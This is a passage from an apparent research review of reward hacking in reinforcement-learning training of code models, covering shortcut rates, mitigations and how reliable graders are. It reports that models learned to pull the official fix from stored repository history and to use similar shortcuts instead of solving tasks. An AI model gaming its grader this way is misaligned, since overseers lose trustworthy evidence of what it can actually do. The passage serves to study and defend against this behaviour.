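Some shortcuts can be blocked more permanently. Liu and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter model learned to look for the official fix in the project's stored history. It did so in about 5% of rollouts at step 10 and 99% by step 200. The researchers now delete that history before the model starts and block its internet access. In a separate trial, a 27-billion-parameter model used such shortcuts in 19 of 60 attempts without these restrictions and in none with them. Developers don't have to redesign this protection each time the policy improves, but they do have to check that it works.

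The results on contest problems also count against the strongest version of the argument. CodeHacker's tests came fairly close to accepting only correct programs, and in Zhang's leaky-suite study, exploitation didn't grow even though the tests were weak and never changed. Rice's theorem, to which the Qwen Team also appeals, doesn't show that a training grader must fail in practice. The theorem implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly, but a training grader only has to judge the programs that one policy writes, on chosen inputs and within a time limit.

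The argument is more convincing for repository tasks, where the issue often leaves room for disagreement about what is correct. Liu and colleagues' audit can reduce that disagreement before training, but one model wrote all its trial patches. Repeating the audit during training, with patches from the policy being trained, would show whether a grader that passed at the start is still reliable.
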